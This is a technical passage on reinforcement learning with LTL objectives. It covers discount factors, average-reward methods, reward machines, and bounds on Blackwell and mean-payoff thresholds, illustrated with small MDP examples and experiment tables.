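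The theorem assumes a finite environment, exact transition probabilities and a fixed policy. Xuan and Wang leave value iteration and Q-learning to future work because changing the policy can create new rejecting classes. Suppose a state has a value of 0.6 under a policy that leaves it, and the policy then changes to stay there forever. The true value is now 0, but because the waiting step is not discounted, the state's update equation becomes v = v and the estimate stays at 0.6. Resetting all values to 0 after each policy change restores the guarantee but discards the earlier computation.

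Value iteration, which picks the best action in every update, converges if its estimates start at zero and the program has the exact transition probabilities. After k updates, each estimate is the highest expected return the agent can earn in k steps. Because no reward is negative, this rises to the highest expected return overall as k grows. But waiting and leaving can still have equal values, so the program also needs a tie-breaking rule that picks an action that makes progress. The argument does not extend to Q-learning, because its random samples can make estimates too high.

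### A test with tables and neural networks

In later experiments, the same group evaluated a fixed policy for the baby-minding robot with γ = 1. Their version of the product MDP has 1,040 states, four of which form a rejecting recurrent class. With values initialized to zero, six million updates solved the Bellman equation almost exactly. The largest difference between a state's value and its satisfaction probability was still 0.446 at γ_B = 0.999, but it fell to 0.074 at 0.9999 and 0.0079 at 0.99999.

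These differences come from the objective, not incomplete convergence. They closely match the values of a failing loop with ε = 1/800, which makes about 800 accepting visits before it fails. When the group started from 0.1 or random values instead, the four rejecting states kept positive values, which distorted the values of states that lead to them.

Starting from zero does not work as well with a neural network, because training it on one state also changes its output for others. The group compared three ways of training a network at γ_B = 0.999:

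- They trained on all states from the usual random start.
- They trained on all states but set the network's initial outputs to about 0.
- They left out the four rejecting states and used 0 as their value.

In all three cases, the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation fell below 10⁻⁵. But the estimated values were much more accurate when the group fixed the values of the rejecting states at 0. When the outputs only started near 0, the values of these states soon drifted away from 0. A small training error is therefore weak evidence that the values are right. The experiment covered one policy for one task and did not test whether the inaccurate values would lead an agent to choose worse actions.

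### Which methods are affected and what the remedies cost

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* lists four methods that allow γ = 1, including those of Voloshin and colleagues and of Shao and Kwiatkowska. The problem affects Voloshin and colleagues most directly, because their objective requires γ = 1 and they use Q-learning to train both tables and neural networks. Their PPO agents also learn from sums of observed rewards, which are correctly 0 in a trap.

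Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiments avoid the problem because they use γ = 0.99, but their theorem on the convergence of Q-learning does not exclude γ = 1. In the random-exit method of Hahn and colleagues, the equation for a trap is also v = v, which any value satisfies, because the chance of reaching the exit from there depends only on itself. Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below one, so their Bellman equation has a single solution.

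The simplest remedy is to set γ slightly below one. This removes the false solutions and the tie between waiting and leaving, and it requires no knowledge of the transition graph. However, long gaps between accepting visits then reduce the return again, so 1 − γ must be very small. This makes errors in the starting values shrink slowly. With γ = 0.99999 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for a trap with a single action takes about 2.3 million updates to fall by a factor of ten.

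Starting the values at zero takes no extra work in a table, but it removes the encouragement to explore that high starting values give the agent. The proven guarantee also applies only to exact updates, and a neural network does not keep the zero values fixed.

Detecting rejecting classes works for both tables and networks, but the agent needs many samples to learn the graph. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the agent must try an action about 460 times in a state to have a 99 percent chance of seeing any particular transition. The agent would also give up a main advantage of these rewards, which Xuan and Wang describe as avoiding the graph analysis used in conventional model checking.

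## Replacing discounted return with average reward

The two-discount scheme and eventual discounting keep a discount factor and change where it applies. Average reward removes it altogether. The *limit-average reward* of a policy is its long-run mean reward per step,

lim inf (t → ∞) of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{t−1}) / t],

where r_i is the reward at step i. The "lim inf" is only needed for policies whose running average never settles down. Under a memoryless policy on a finite product MDP the average converges, and its limit depends only on the recurrent classes:

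limit-average reward = sum over recurrent classes of (probability of ending in the class) × (mean reward per step in the class).

Rewards earned in a finite prefix of a run don't affect its long-run average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first 1,000 steps change the average over t steps by at most 1,000/t, which goes to zero as t grows. This suits recurrence, because whether a run satisfies a Büchi condition depends only on which states it visits infinitely often.

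Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at each accepting state. In the delay example, where the agent revisits the goal at every later step, the average reward is 1 for the certain route and p for the risky route, however long the detour is. The failing loop visits accepting states only finitely many times, so its long-run average is 0, while the certain loop's is 1/m. The agent therefore ranks both pairs correctly for all values of p, ε and m, without a discount factor.

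### Frequency still matters

In the frequency example, action A has an average reward of 1/2 and action B an average of α, so the agent chooses B whenever α exceeds 1/2, as it does under ordinary discounting with γ close to one. Longer gaps between visits to accepting states make the error worse. A policy that is certain to visit an accepting state every 1,000 steps has an average reward of 0.001, so the agent would give it up for a 0.2 percent chance of reaching an accepting state that it can revisit at every step.

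The formula for recurrent classes shows that average reward equals the satisfaction probability if the mean reward is 1 in every class with an accepting state and 0 in every other class. When the agent earns 1 per accepting visit, the mean is instead the frequency of those visits, so we have to change the reward as well as replace discounted return with average reward.

Adding an absorbing state is one way to change it. Shao mentions a 2019 method that adds sink states to the product MDP and turns LTL satisfaction into a limit-average problem. Hahn and colleagues' random exits can be put in this form. If the exit state gives a reward of 1 at every step and all other states give 0, the limit-average reward is the probability of exiting, which equals the scaled return under eventual discounting. This reward is therefore higher for A than for B, but it is still too high for the failing loop,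 and the exit probability is still a parameter that has to suit the environment. Finding a reward that needs no such parameter is harder.

### Rewards without memory

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that a reward that depends only on the current transition of the environment cannot express every LTL task. In its example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, action a keeps the car where it is and action b takes it to the station. From the station, b takes it back to the road. Nothing is random. If p marks a visit to the station, the formula is

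¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p).

A successful car takes action a some number of times, visits the station once, returns, and then takes action a forever. Its limit-average reward is the reward for taking a on the road. A car that never leaves the road has the same average but fails the task. Any reward that makes success optimal therefore makes this failure optimal too. A bonus for visiting the station doesn't help, because the car receives it only once. The argument holds even if the designer knows every transition probability.

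The product MDP removes this difficulty, since "on the road, not yet visited" and "on the road, visited once" are different states that can pay different rewards. But an appendix to the paper shows that memoryless rewards can also fail when the past is irrelevant. The task there is to see a label c infinitely often, and the agent has two options:

- The risky action leads with probability p₁ to a state where the agent sees c at every step, and otherwise to a trap.
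- The patient action leaves the agent where it is with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it past c and back to the start.

If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, the risky action always succeeds and the patient action never leaves the start, so the reward per step in the c state must be higher than the reward for staying put. If both probabilities are slightly below 1, the patient action satisfies the task with probability one, because the agent keeps returning to c, though rarely. But its average reward is still close to the reward for staying put, while the risky action's average is still close to the reward in the c state. The agent therefore takes the risky action, which satisfies the task with probability only p₁. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities cannot choose a reward that avoids this.

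### Machines that read only labels

A *reward machine* adds finite memory to a reward function. It runs alongside the environment, updates its own state at each step, and outputs a reward that depends on that state and the current transition. Alur and colleagues study machines that read only the labels, so that a designer could build one machine per formula and use it in every environment.

Such machines are enough for simple tasks. For "eventually reach the goal", the machine outputs a reward of 0 until it reads the goal label and 1 at every step from then on, so the limit-average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "never enter an unsafe state", it outputs 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

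Reward machines are not enough for "b infinitely often". Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step where b held within the last K steps. Any loop that visits b at least once every K steps has a mean reward of 1, so small differences in frequency among these loops don't matter. But a loop that visits b every 2K steps has a mean reward of 1/2, so the agent prefers a 60 percent chance of a faster loop to the certainty of this one, even though this one always satisfies the specification. With a larger K, the same problem occurs for loops with longer gaps between visits.

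Alur and colleagues prove that every label-only machine fails in this way. Their argument concerns the cycles through the machine's states:

1. Call a cycle positive if the machine reads b at every step of it, and negative if it never reads b. An agent that has to choose between the two must choose the positive one, so every positive cycle needs a higher mean reward than every negative cycle. The machine has finitely many cycles, so the difference is at least some g > 0.
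2. Some negative cycle has a state from which the machine can read b and later return. An environment can send the machine round this cycle many times, then through the detour with b, and repeat the pattern forever. This satisfies the formula, but if the detours are rare enough, the mean reward is at least g/2 below that of any positive cycle.
3. Let the agent choose between this pattern and a gamble that leads to a positive cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead state. If p is below 1 but close enough to it, the gamble has the higher average reward and the lower satisfaction probability.

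In the proof, the machine is fixed before the environment is chosen. Alur and colleagues therefore left open whether a designer who knows the environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities, could build a machine that works.

### Paying the agent to commit to one loop

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that the answer is yes by giving an explicit construction. The construction uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the agent makes no jumps. An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from the good set and none from the bad set.

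Suppose the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component does not ensure that the agent satisfies the specification, because the agent can stay in the component without visiting its accepting states. For example, a patrol robot that stayed in the yellow room forever would earn the full reward.

The construction removes this freedom by using *accepting simple end components*, which allow exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows those actions visits every state of the component infinitely often, including an accepting one. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. An algorithm can find one by picking a state that allows several actions, keeping an action that starts a path to an accepting state, deleting the other actions and any states that are no longer reachable, and repeating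 until each state allows only one action.

The designer lists enough simple components to cover every product state that belongs to one. Components can overlap, so each covered state takes its prescribed action from the first component on the list that contains it. The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and follows two rules:

- It pays 1 at every step in a covered state and 0 elsewhere.
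- If the agent takes any other action in a covered state, the machine moves to a sink and pays 0 forever.

An agent that keeps to the prescribed actions can only switch to components earlier on the list, so it eventually settles in one component. Its run then has an average reward of 1, while every other run has an average of 0.

In the petrol-station example, the automaton counts visits as none, one, or more than one. The only accepting simple end component is "on the road, visited once" with action a. The machine gives a reward of 0 before the visit, and then 1 per step for as long as the car stays on the road. The average reward is 0 if the car never visits the station or visits it more than once, and 1 if it visits exactly once, even if it waits a million steps before setting off.

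The table compares this machine with a reward of 1 per accepting visit, for p = 0.9, α = 0.6, ε = 0.01 and m = 10.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average of accepting visits | Average under the reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay: certain route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay: risky route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Frequency: action A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frequency: action B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Certain loop | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
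| Failing loop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action A's loop now gives a reward of 1 at its non-accepting step too, so the number of steps between accepting visits no longer affects the average. The failing loop is not an end component, because its action can lead out of the loop, so it gives no reward even before the trap is reached.

### Why the best policies coincide

The proof rests on a lemma with two parts:

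1. The limit-average reward of any policy is at most its satisfaction probability.
2. For any policy π, some policy π′ has a limit-average reward at least as high as the satisfaction probability of π.

The first part holds because a run has an average reward of 1 only if it settles in a simple component, and such a run satisfies the formula with probability one. For the second part, let π′ copy π until it reaches a covered state and then take the prescribed actions. A run of π that satisfies the formula reaches a covered state with probability one, and from there π′ receives reward 1 at every step.

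Together, the two parts imply that the highest limit-average reward equals the highest satisfaction probability, so a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. If a policy's average reward is within η of the best, its satisfaction probability is at least that average, and so is also within η of the best. Discounted return gives no such guarantee at a fixed γ, since in the failing-loop example even a policy that maximises it exactly can have satisfaction probability 0.

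The lemma doesn't guarantee that every good policy earns a high reward. An agent that satisfies the formula by alternating between two routes through a component deviates from the prescribed actions and earns 0. This doesn't affect the optimum, because the agent can do equally well by keeping to one route.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

A learning agent usually doesn't know which transitions are possible, so it cannot compute the components in advance. The general version of the machine therefore also stores the set E of product transitions that have occurred so far. At each step it computes the simple components as if E were the complete list, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent is in one of them. A flag switches the reward off when the agent deviates from a prescribed action, and switches it on again when the agent discovers a new transition, which may change the components.

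In the petrol-station example, the machine starts with an empty set and gives no reward. The car visits the station, returns to the road and takes action a once. The machine has then recorded that a leads back to the same product state, so it identifies the component and gives a reward of 1 per step while the car stays there. If the car later returns to the station, it leaves the component for good and receives no more reward.

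The machine can be temporarily wrong. In the failing loop, it records that the action leads back to the accepting state and gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent falls into the trap. But an agent that stays in an apparent component forever takes each of the component's actions infinitely often, so with probability one it eventually sees every possible outcome. An apparent component that is never ruled out is therefore real, and the two-part lemma still holds.

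These temporary rewards matter if a learner approximates average reward by discounted return, as the paper does to solve the problem, using a series of discount factors rising to one. With ε = 0.01, the failing loop has a value of γ(1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), because the machine gives reward from the second step on. The certain loop with m = 10 has a value of γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), because the machine gives reward at every step once it has seen a full round. The agent chooses correctly when γ exceeds about 0.97, compared with 0.9989 when it received 1 per accepting visit. The new reward helps a great deal in this example, but the required γ still depends on ε.

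The general machine is very large because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the size of the product. The petrol-station task has 2 places, 3 automaton states and 2 actions, which gives 24 conceivable transitions and about 17 million sets. A program need not store sets that never occur, but a learner still has to treat the same position with two different sets as two different states. If the possible transitions are known, the machine is only about as large as the automaton, and the paper describes how to build it in polynomial time.

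Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that the method has never been implemented. They use no rewards and directly maximise the probability of reaching a target set, a problem to which LTL tasks can be reduced. The reward-machine construction answers the question Alur and colleagues left open, but it has not yet produced a practical algorithm.

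Standard average-reward algorithms also fit the construction poorly because they usually assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The sink breaks this assumption, and so does the automaton, since a car that has visited the station twice can never return to "visited once".

### Learning in one uninterrupted run

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the tasks and environments so that standard algorithms apply. Omega-regular specifications are those that Büchi automata can express, and they include all LTL formulas. The agent learns over a single lifetime, without being reset to a starting state after a mistake.

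They assume that the environment is communicating and that the task is an *absolute liveness* specification, meaning that adding any finite sequence in front of a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. An LTL formula φ has this property if it is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. "Eventually a", "a infinitely often" and "a forever from some point on" all qualify. The patrol task qualifies only without its "never blue" clause, and "exactly one visit to the petrol station" does not qualify.

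Kazemi and colleagues note that F φ captures the eventual satisfaction of any φ. For the patrol, however, F φ allows the robot to enter the blue room any finite number of times before it starts satisfying φ. This changes the task if the blue room is, for example, a stairwell that the robot must never enter.

Under these assumptions, the best achievable satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, because an agent that can satisfy the specification at all can reach a suitable end component from anywhere with probability one. The frequency example cannot arise, because it needs a trap. The method therefore avoids trading satisfaction probability for frequency by restricting the problem, whereas the machine that rewards the agent for committing to one loop avoids it through the reward.

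The product MDP can contain traps even when the environment does not. For the task "a forever from some point on, or not-a forever from some point on", the automaton must commit to one half in advance and cannot switch later. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a negative reward c for each reset. Resets make the product communicating, and they are harmless for absolute liveness because everything before the last reset is only a finite prefix.

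An agent that resets forever never satisfies the automaton's condition, so c must be low enough to make endless resetting unattractive. Suppose the task is "a infinitely often, or b forever from some point on". One loop visits a every 10 steps. Another never visits a, but stays in b for 99 steps and then leaves for one step, and the agent resets and guesses again. With c = −1, the second loop has an average reward of about (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, compared with 0.1 for the first, although it never satisfies the task. The agent prefers the first loop only if c is below about −89.

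Kazemi and colleagues prove that a suitable c always exists. Let f be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the memoryless policies that reset forever. If c is below −1/f, all these policies have a negative average. A policy that never resets has an average of at least 0, so an optimal policy resets only finitely often. It must also have the same average in every recurrent class, since the agent could otherwise move from a worse class to a better one. If that average is positive, every class contains an accepting transition and the satisfaction probability is 1. If it is 0, no policy can reach an accepting transition.

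The number f depends on the unknown environment, so c is a parameter of the same kind as the discount factor. The guarantee also covers only memoryless policies on the product. Under the specification "a forever from some point on", an agent with unlimited memory could stay in a for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. The average reward approaches 1 because the resets become rarer, but the agent never stays in a for good.

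### Differential Q-learning and the experiments

Kazemi and colleagues train the agent with Differential Q-learning, an average-reward version of Q-learning. It keeps a table of action values Q and an estimate r̄ of the best achievable reward per step. After each transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes

error = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and moves both Q(s, a) and r̄ a little in the direction of the error. Subtracting r̄ takes over the role of the discount factor in keeping the values finite. The estimate r̄ converges to the best average if the product is communicating, the values are unique up to a constant, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state at comparable rates.

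When the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept, the program also resets it automatically, at cost c. This shortens failed attempts without changing which policies are optimal.

The test set had ten environments with between 4 and 2,592 states. The baselines were the random-exit method of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, both with Q-learning. In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment to its starting state. Each method ran with 200 random parameter settings per environment, for 10 million steps each. In many environments, neither baseline found a satisfying policy with any setting. The average-reward method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 in all ten environments, though not with every setting.

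This is good evidence for the combined method but weaker evidence for average reward itself. Only the new method had the reset action, so the baselines could not undo a wrong jump made early in a run. It would be more informative to give a discounted agent the reset action too. That agent might still do worse, because a few resets don't affect a long-run average but can greatly reduce a discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward from all future steps is less than 100. One environment used a reset penalty of c = −150, so a discounted agent there would get a higher return by staying in a dead automaton state than by resetting.

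In the second experiment, the baselines trained in episodes, while the average-reward agent still learned in one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned every method by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives the training times in seconds, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Product states | Average reward | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
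|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

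Discounting is competitive when episodes are available. The average-reward method was the fastest in three environments and the slowest in three others, including the two with the largest products. A penalty of c = −1 was enough in eight environments. The other two used −2 and −150, so the required penalty can vary widely.

### Adding a long-run reward

In a longer paper first released in 2025, Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to environments that also contain states the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Deleting a finite prefix from a run, as well as adding one, must then not change whether the run satisfies the specification. "Infinitely often a" meets this condition, but "eventually a" does not.

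The paper also adds a second objective. Among the policies that maximise the satisfaction probability, the agent should find one with the highest average of some external reward, known as the mean payoff. The best policy may need unlimited memory. Suppose the agent must visit a infinitely often but earns 1 per step only while it stays away from a. If it stays away for k steps between visits, its average is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198 but never 1. If it increases k after every visit, it still visits a infinitely often, but the visits become so rare that its limit-average reward is 1.

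A reward machine with one extra bit combines the two objectives into a single average reward. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the external reward. At each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β, and the agent then receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition, which switches the bit back to 0. The agent therefore has to show from time to time that it can still make progress on the task. Resets carry a separate, larger penalty.

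Kazemi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, a small enough β and large enough penalties lead to a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability and comes within that tolerance of the best mean payoff. If the agent then lowers β towards zero while following this policy, it reaches the best mean payoff exactly. As with c in the first method, the required values of β and the penalties depend on the environment.

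They tested the construction on seven environments with at most 28 states each, using β = 0.05 by default. The learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all seven. In the two-state example above, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. In the other six environments, where the best possible average was 0, it ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. The tests did not include a discounted baseline.

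## How close to one the discount factor must be in a known environment

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a discount factor, though average-reward algorithms do not. The two-discount scheme and ordinary discounting with a suitable reward are both guaranteed to work for some value close enough to one. A designer who knows the environment can work out how close, which depends on how much the policies' satisfaction probabilities differ and how long runs take to succeed or fail.

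### An estimate for the two-discount scheme

The two-discount scheme ranks policies correctly once every policy's value is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, where d is the smallest gap between two different satisfaction probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues do not calculate discount factors that achieve this. The estimate below is not in their paper but follows from the upper and lower bounds in their proof. As before, a failing run takes m′ steps on average to get trapped, a successful run takes m steps to reach an accepting state that it will keep revisiting, and n is the average number of other steps between two visits to that state.

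Rewards on failing runs raise a policy's value above its satisfaction probability by at most 1 − γ_B^m′, which is at most m′(1 − γ_B). This excess is no more than d/2 if

1 − γ_B ≤ d/(2m′).

Delays lower the value. The lower bound multiplies the satisfaction probability by γ^m, which is at least 1 − m(1 − γ), and by a second factor, which is at least 1 − n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B). Together they cost at most (1 − γ)(m + n/(1 − γ_B)), which is no more than d/2 if

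1 − γ ≤ (d/2)/(m + n/(1 − γ_B)).

The term m usually matters little, because n/(1 − γ_B) is much larger. Without m, the condition becomes 1 − γ ≤ (1 − γ_B) · d/(2n).

For d = 0.1, m′ = 100 and n = 10, these conditions give γ_B = 0.9995 and γ = 0.9999975. If successful runs take m = 100 steps to get started, the largest allowed value of 1 − γ falls by only half a percent. Combining the two conditions gives 1 − γ ≈ d²/(4m′n), so halving the gap requires γ to be four times closer to one. The estimate splits the gap evenly between the two errors, which permits the largest 1 − γ.

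The averages m and n only need to describe one policy with the highest satisfaction probability, because undervaluing a worse policy does no harm. The average m′ has to cover every policy the agent might overrate, but it is larger than necessary. The proof bounds the return of a failing run by its number of accepting visits, so O, the expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, can replace m′.

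For the failing loop with ε = 0.01 and a rival that succeeds with probability 0.4, the estimate gives a value of 1 − γ_B about three times smaller than necessary.

By this estimate, Bozkurt and colleagues' settings, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, keep the gap within 0.1 if failing runs make at most 5 accepting visits on average and the best policy spends fewer than 50 steps between visits. They may also do so in other environments, but these bounds do not guarantee it.

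Under eventual discounting, a policy's value is never below its probability of satisfying the specification, so the second condition is unnecessary and 1 − γ_B ≤ d/O is enough. With d = 0.1 and O = 100, this holds for γ_B ≥ 0.999.

### How small the gap can be

The gap between two routes' satisfaction probabilities can be tiny even in a small environment. Suppose a route fails only if 20 fair coin flips in a row come up tails, which takes a few dozen states to model. Its satisfaction probability is 1 − 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth below 1. If this is the risky route in the delay example, the agent prefers the certain route only when 1 − γ is below about 10⁻⁷.

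Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap for the task of reaching a target set. The bound depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A and a quantity D. For each state and action, they take the least common multiple of the denominators of the transition probabilities, and D is the largest of these multiples. For example, if a robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1, then D = 10.

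Their theorem compares the probabilities of reaching the target under two deterministic memoryless policies. Either these probabilities agree in every state, or their absolute differences, added up over all states, come to at least

(2D)^(−2AS) · 2^(−2S).

In the proof, the probabilities under each policy solve a system of linear equations. Multiplying each equation by a suitable number turns its coefficients into integers. By Cramer's rule, which expresses solutions as ratios of determinants, each probability is then a fraction p/q, where q is an integer no larger than (2D)^(AS) · 2^S. Two unequal fractions p/q and p′/q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), which gives the bound.

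The argument with fractions applies to each state separately, so the limit on the sum over states also holds for the starting state. A limit on the sum would not be enough by itself, because the policies could differ a lot in a remote state and hardly at all in the starting state.

The proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, which is false for a robot that waits forever. A small change to the argument removes this assumption and improves the bound. For each policy, we can drop the equations for actions it never takes and for states from which it cannot reach the target. At most S equations remain, so the denominators are at most (2D)^S and the gap is at least (2D)^(−2S). The revised argument also covers LTL tasks, because a policy's satisfaction probability is its probability of reaching one of its own recurrent classes that contains an accepting state.

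With 10 product states, 2 actions and D = 10, the published bound is about 10⁻⁵⁸ and the improved one is about 10⁻²⁶. Neither is practical for choosing γ. With d = 10⁻²⁶, m′ = 100 and n = 10, the two-discount estimate would require 1 − γ below 10⁻⁵⁵, but double-precision arithmetic rounds even 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1.

But designers rarely need the exact optimum. If they replace d in the estimate with the largest loss in satisfaction probability they will accept, the same conditions guarantee that the chosen policy is within that loss of the best. The values γ_B = 0.9995 and γ = 0.9999975 therefore limit the loss to 0.1 in any environment with m′ = 100 and n = 10, even if some policies' satisfaction probabilities differ by only a millionth.

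### Blackwell optimality

Suppose the designer has chosen a reward for which every policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. One example is the reward machine that rewards the agent for committing to one loop. The agent can then learn with ordinary discounting, as long as γ is close enough to one that every discount-optimal policy also maximizes average reward.

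A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it maximises discounted return at every discount factor γ between some threshold and one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that this definition does not tell a designer which γ to use. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, and nothing is random. The discounted returns are

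first action: 1

second action: 6γ − 8γ²

third action: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best again from 1/2 onwards. The first action is therefore Blackwell optimal. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the third action also has a return of 1, so an algorithm could choose it even though it isn't Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest value above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is 3/4 in this example, not 1/2. They note that earlier papers often overlooked this difference.

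The ranking of two policies can also change more often than this. For any even number of chosen values between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a deterministic MDP in which the better of two policies changes at exactly those values of γ. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other leads through a chain of states with different rewards. The return of the chain is a polynomial in γ, and suitable rewards make it cross 1 at the chosen values. Finding the same best policy at γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore does not prove that it remains best for γ closer to 1.

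### Bounding the last crossing

Two policies can change order only at a γ where their values are equal. A fixed policy's values solve the Bellman equations, one linear equation per state. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two values. This difference is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many pairs of deterministic memoryless policies, so above some γ below one, the order of these policies never changes.

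A four-state version of the delay example shows how this works. From the start, a risky action leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a trap. A certain action leads to the goal through one intermediate state. The goal pays 1 at every step. The values at the start are

risky: 0.9γ/(1 − γ)  certain: γ²/(1 − γ)

and the certain action's advantage is γ(γ − 0.9)/(1 − γ). This is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 0.9, so the last crossing is at 0.9.

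Grand-Clément and Petrik use *root separation* to bound the last crossing without calculating it. They turn the difference between two values into a polynomial with integer coefficients and show that γ = 1 is always one of its roots. By a 1979 theorem of Rump, any two different roots of such a polynomial are at least a certain distance apart, which depends on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. Any crossing below one is therefore at least that far from one.

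Suppose all probabilities and rewards are fractions with the common denominator M, and R is the largest absolute value of a reward's numerator. The Blackwell discount factor is then below

1 − 1/(2N^(N/2+2) · (L + 1)^N),

where N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · R · M^(2S) · 4^S.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtain a much better bound in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. They first replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to one. They then have to keep crossings away from 0 instead of 1, which is easy with Cauchy's bound. If every coefficient of an integer polynomial is at most H in absolute value, no positive root is smaller than 1/(2H). For a smaller positive ρ, the lowest-degree nonzero term would outweigh all the others combined, so the sum could not be zero.

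The second step compares only policies that differ in a single state. These comparisons are enough because a policy is discount-optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state improves it. The resulting polynomials have degree at most S − 1, about half the degree in the earlier approach.

Finally, Allamigeon and colleagues limit the coefficients by counting certain tree-like subgraphs of the transition graph. If the rewards are integers of absolute value at most W, and M is now the common denominator of the probabilities alone, the result is

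1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(S−1) · C,

where C is the number of ways to choose half of S + 1 items, rounded down. For large 1/ρ, this is nearly the same as a bound on 1/(1 − γ).

The table applies these results to the four-state example, where S = 4, M = 10 and W = 1. The second row uses the example's own polynomial, 1 − 9ρ, for which H = 9.

| Method | Last crossing is at or below |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.9 |
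| Cauchy's bound for this example's polynomial | 0.947 |
| General bound of Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.999975 |
| General bound of Grand-Clément and Petrik | 1 − 7 × 10⁻⁹² |

Both general bounds are far from the true value because they have to cover every MDP of the same size. The older bound is too close to one for an ordinary program to store, while the newer one is below the γ = 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues chose.

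A general bound on the discount factor requires a limit on the denominators of the transition probabilities. In the delay example, the preferred policy changes at a discount factor of p^(1/10), which approaches one as p does. Two environments with the same states, actions and possible transitions can therefore need very different discount factors.

### Average optimality is enough

Blackwell optimality demands more than an LTL task requires. For γ near one, a policy's discounted return is approximately

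g/(1 − γ) + h,

where g is its average reward and h measures how much it gains or loses before it settles down. A Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest g, then the highest h among the policies with that g, and then win a series of further tie-breaks. With a correctly designed reward, every policy with the highest g already has the highest satisfaction probability, so the designer can ignore the tie-breaks.

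In the example with three actions, the agent ends in a state with zero reward whichever action it takes. All three actions have an average reward of 0, so any γ leads to an average-optimal policy, even though the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

The relevant value is the *mean-payoff threshold*, above which every discount-optimal policy has the highest average reward. It is never higher than the Blackwell discount factor, and in deterministic environments it can be much lower. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment with at least five states, the interest rate at this threshold satisfies

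1/ρ ≤ 4W · (S + 1)S(S − 1)/6,

which is of order WS³. They note that Zwick and Paterson had found a bound of the same order in 1996.

A rough argument explains the cube. In a deterministic environment, every run ends in a loop of at most S steps. The average reward is therefore a fraction with a denominator of at most S, and two different averages differ by at least about 1/S². A policy with a worse average can gain an advantage of order WS before its run reaches the loop. The better average makes up for this once (1/S²)/(1 − γ) exceeds WS, that is, once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds WS³.

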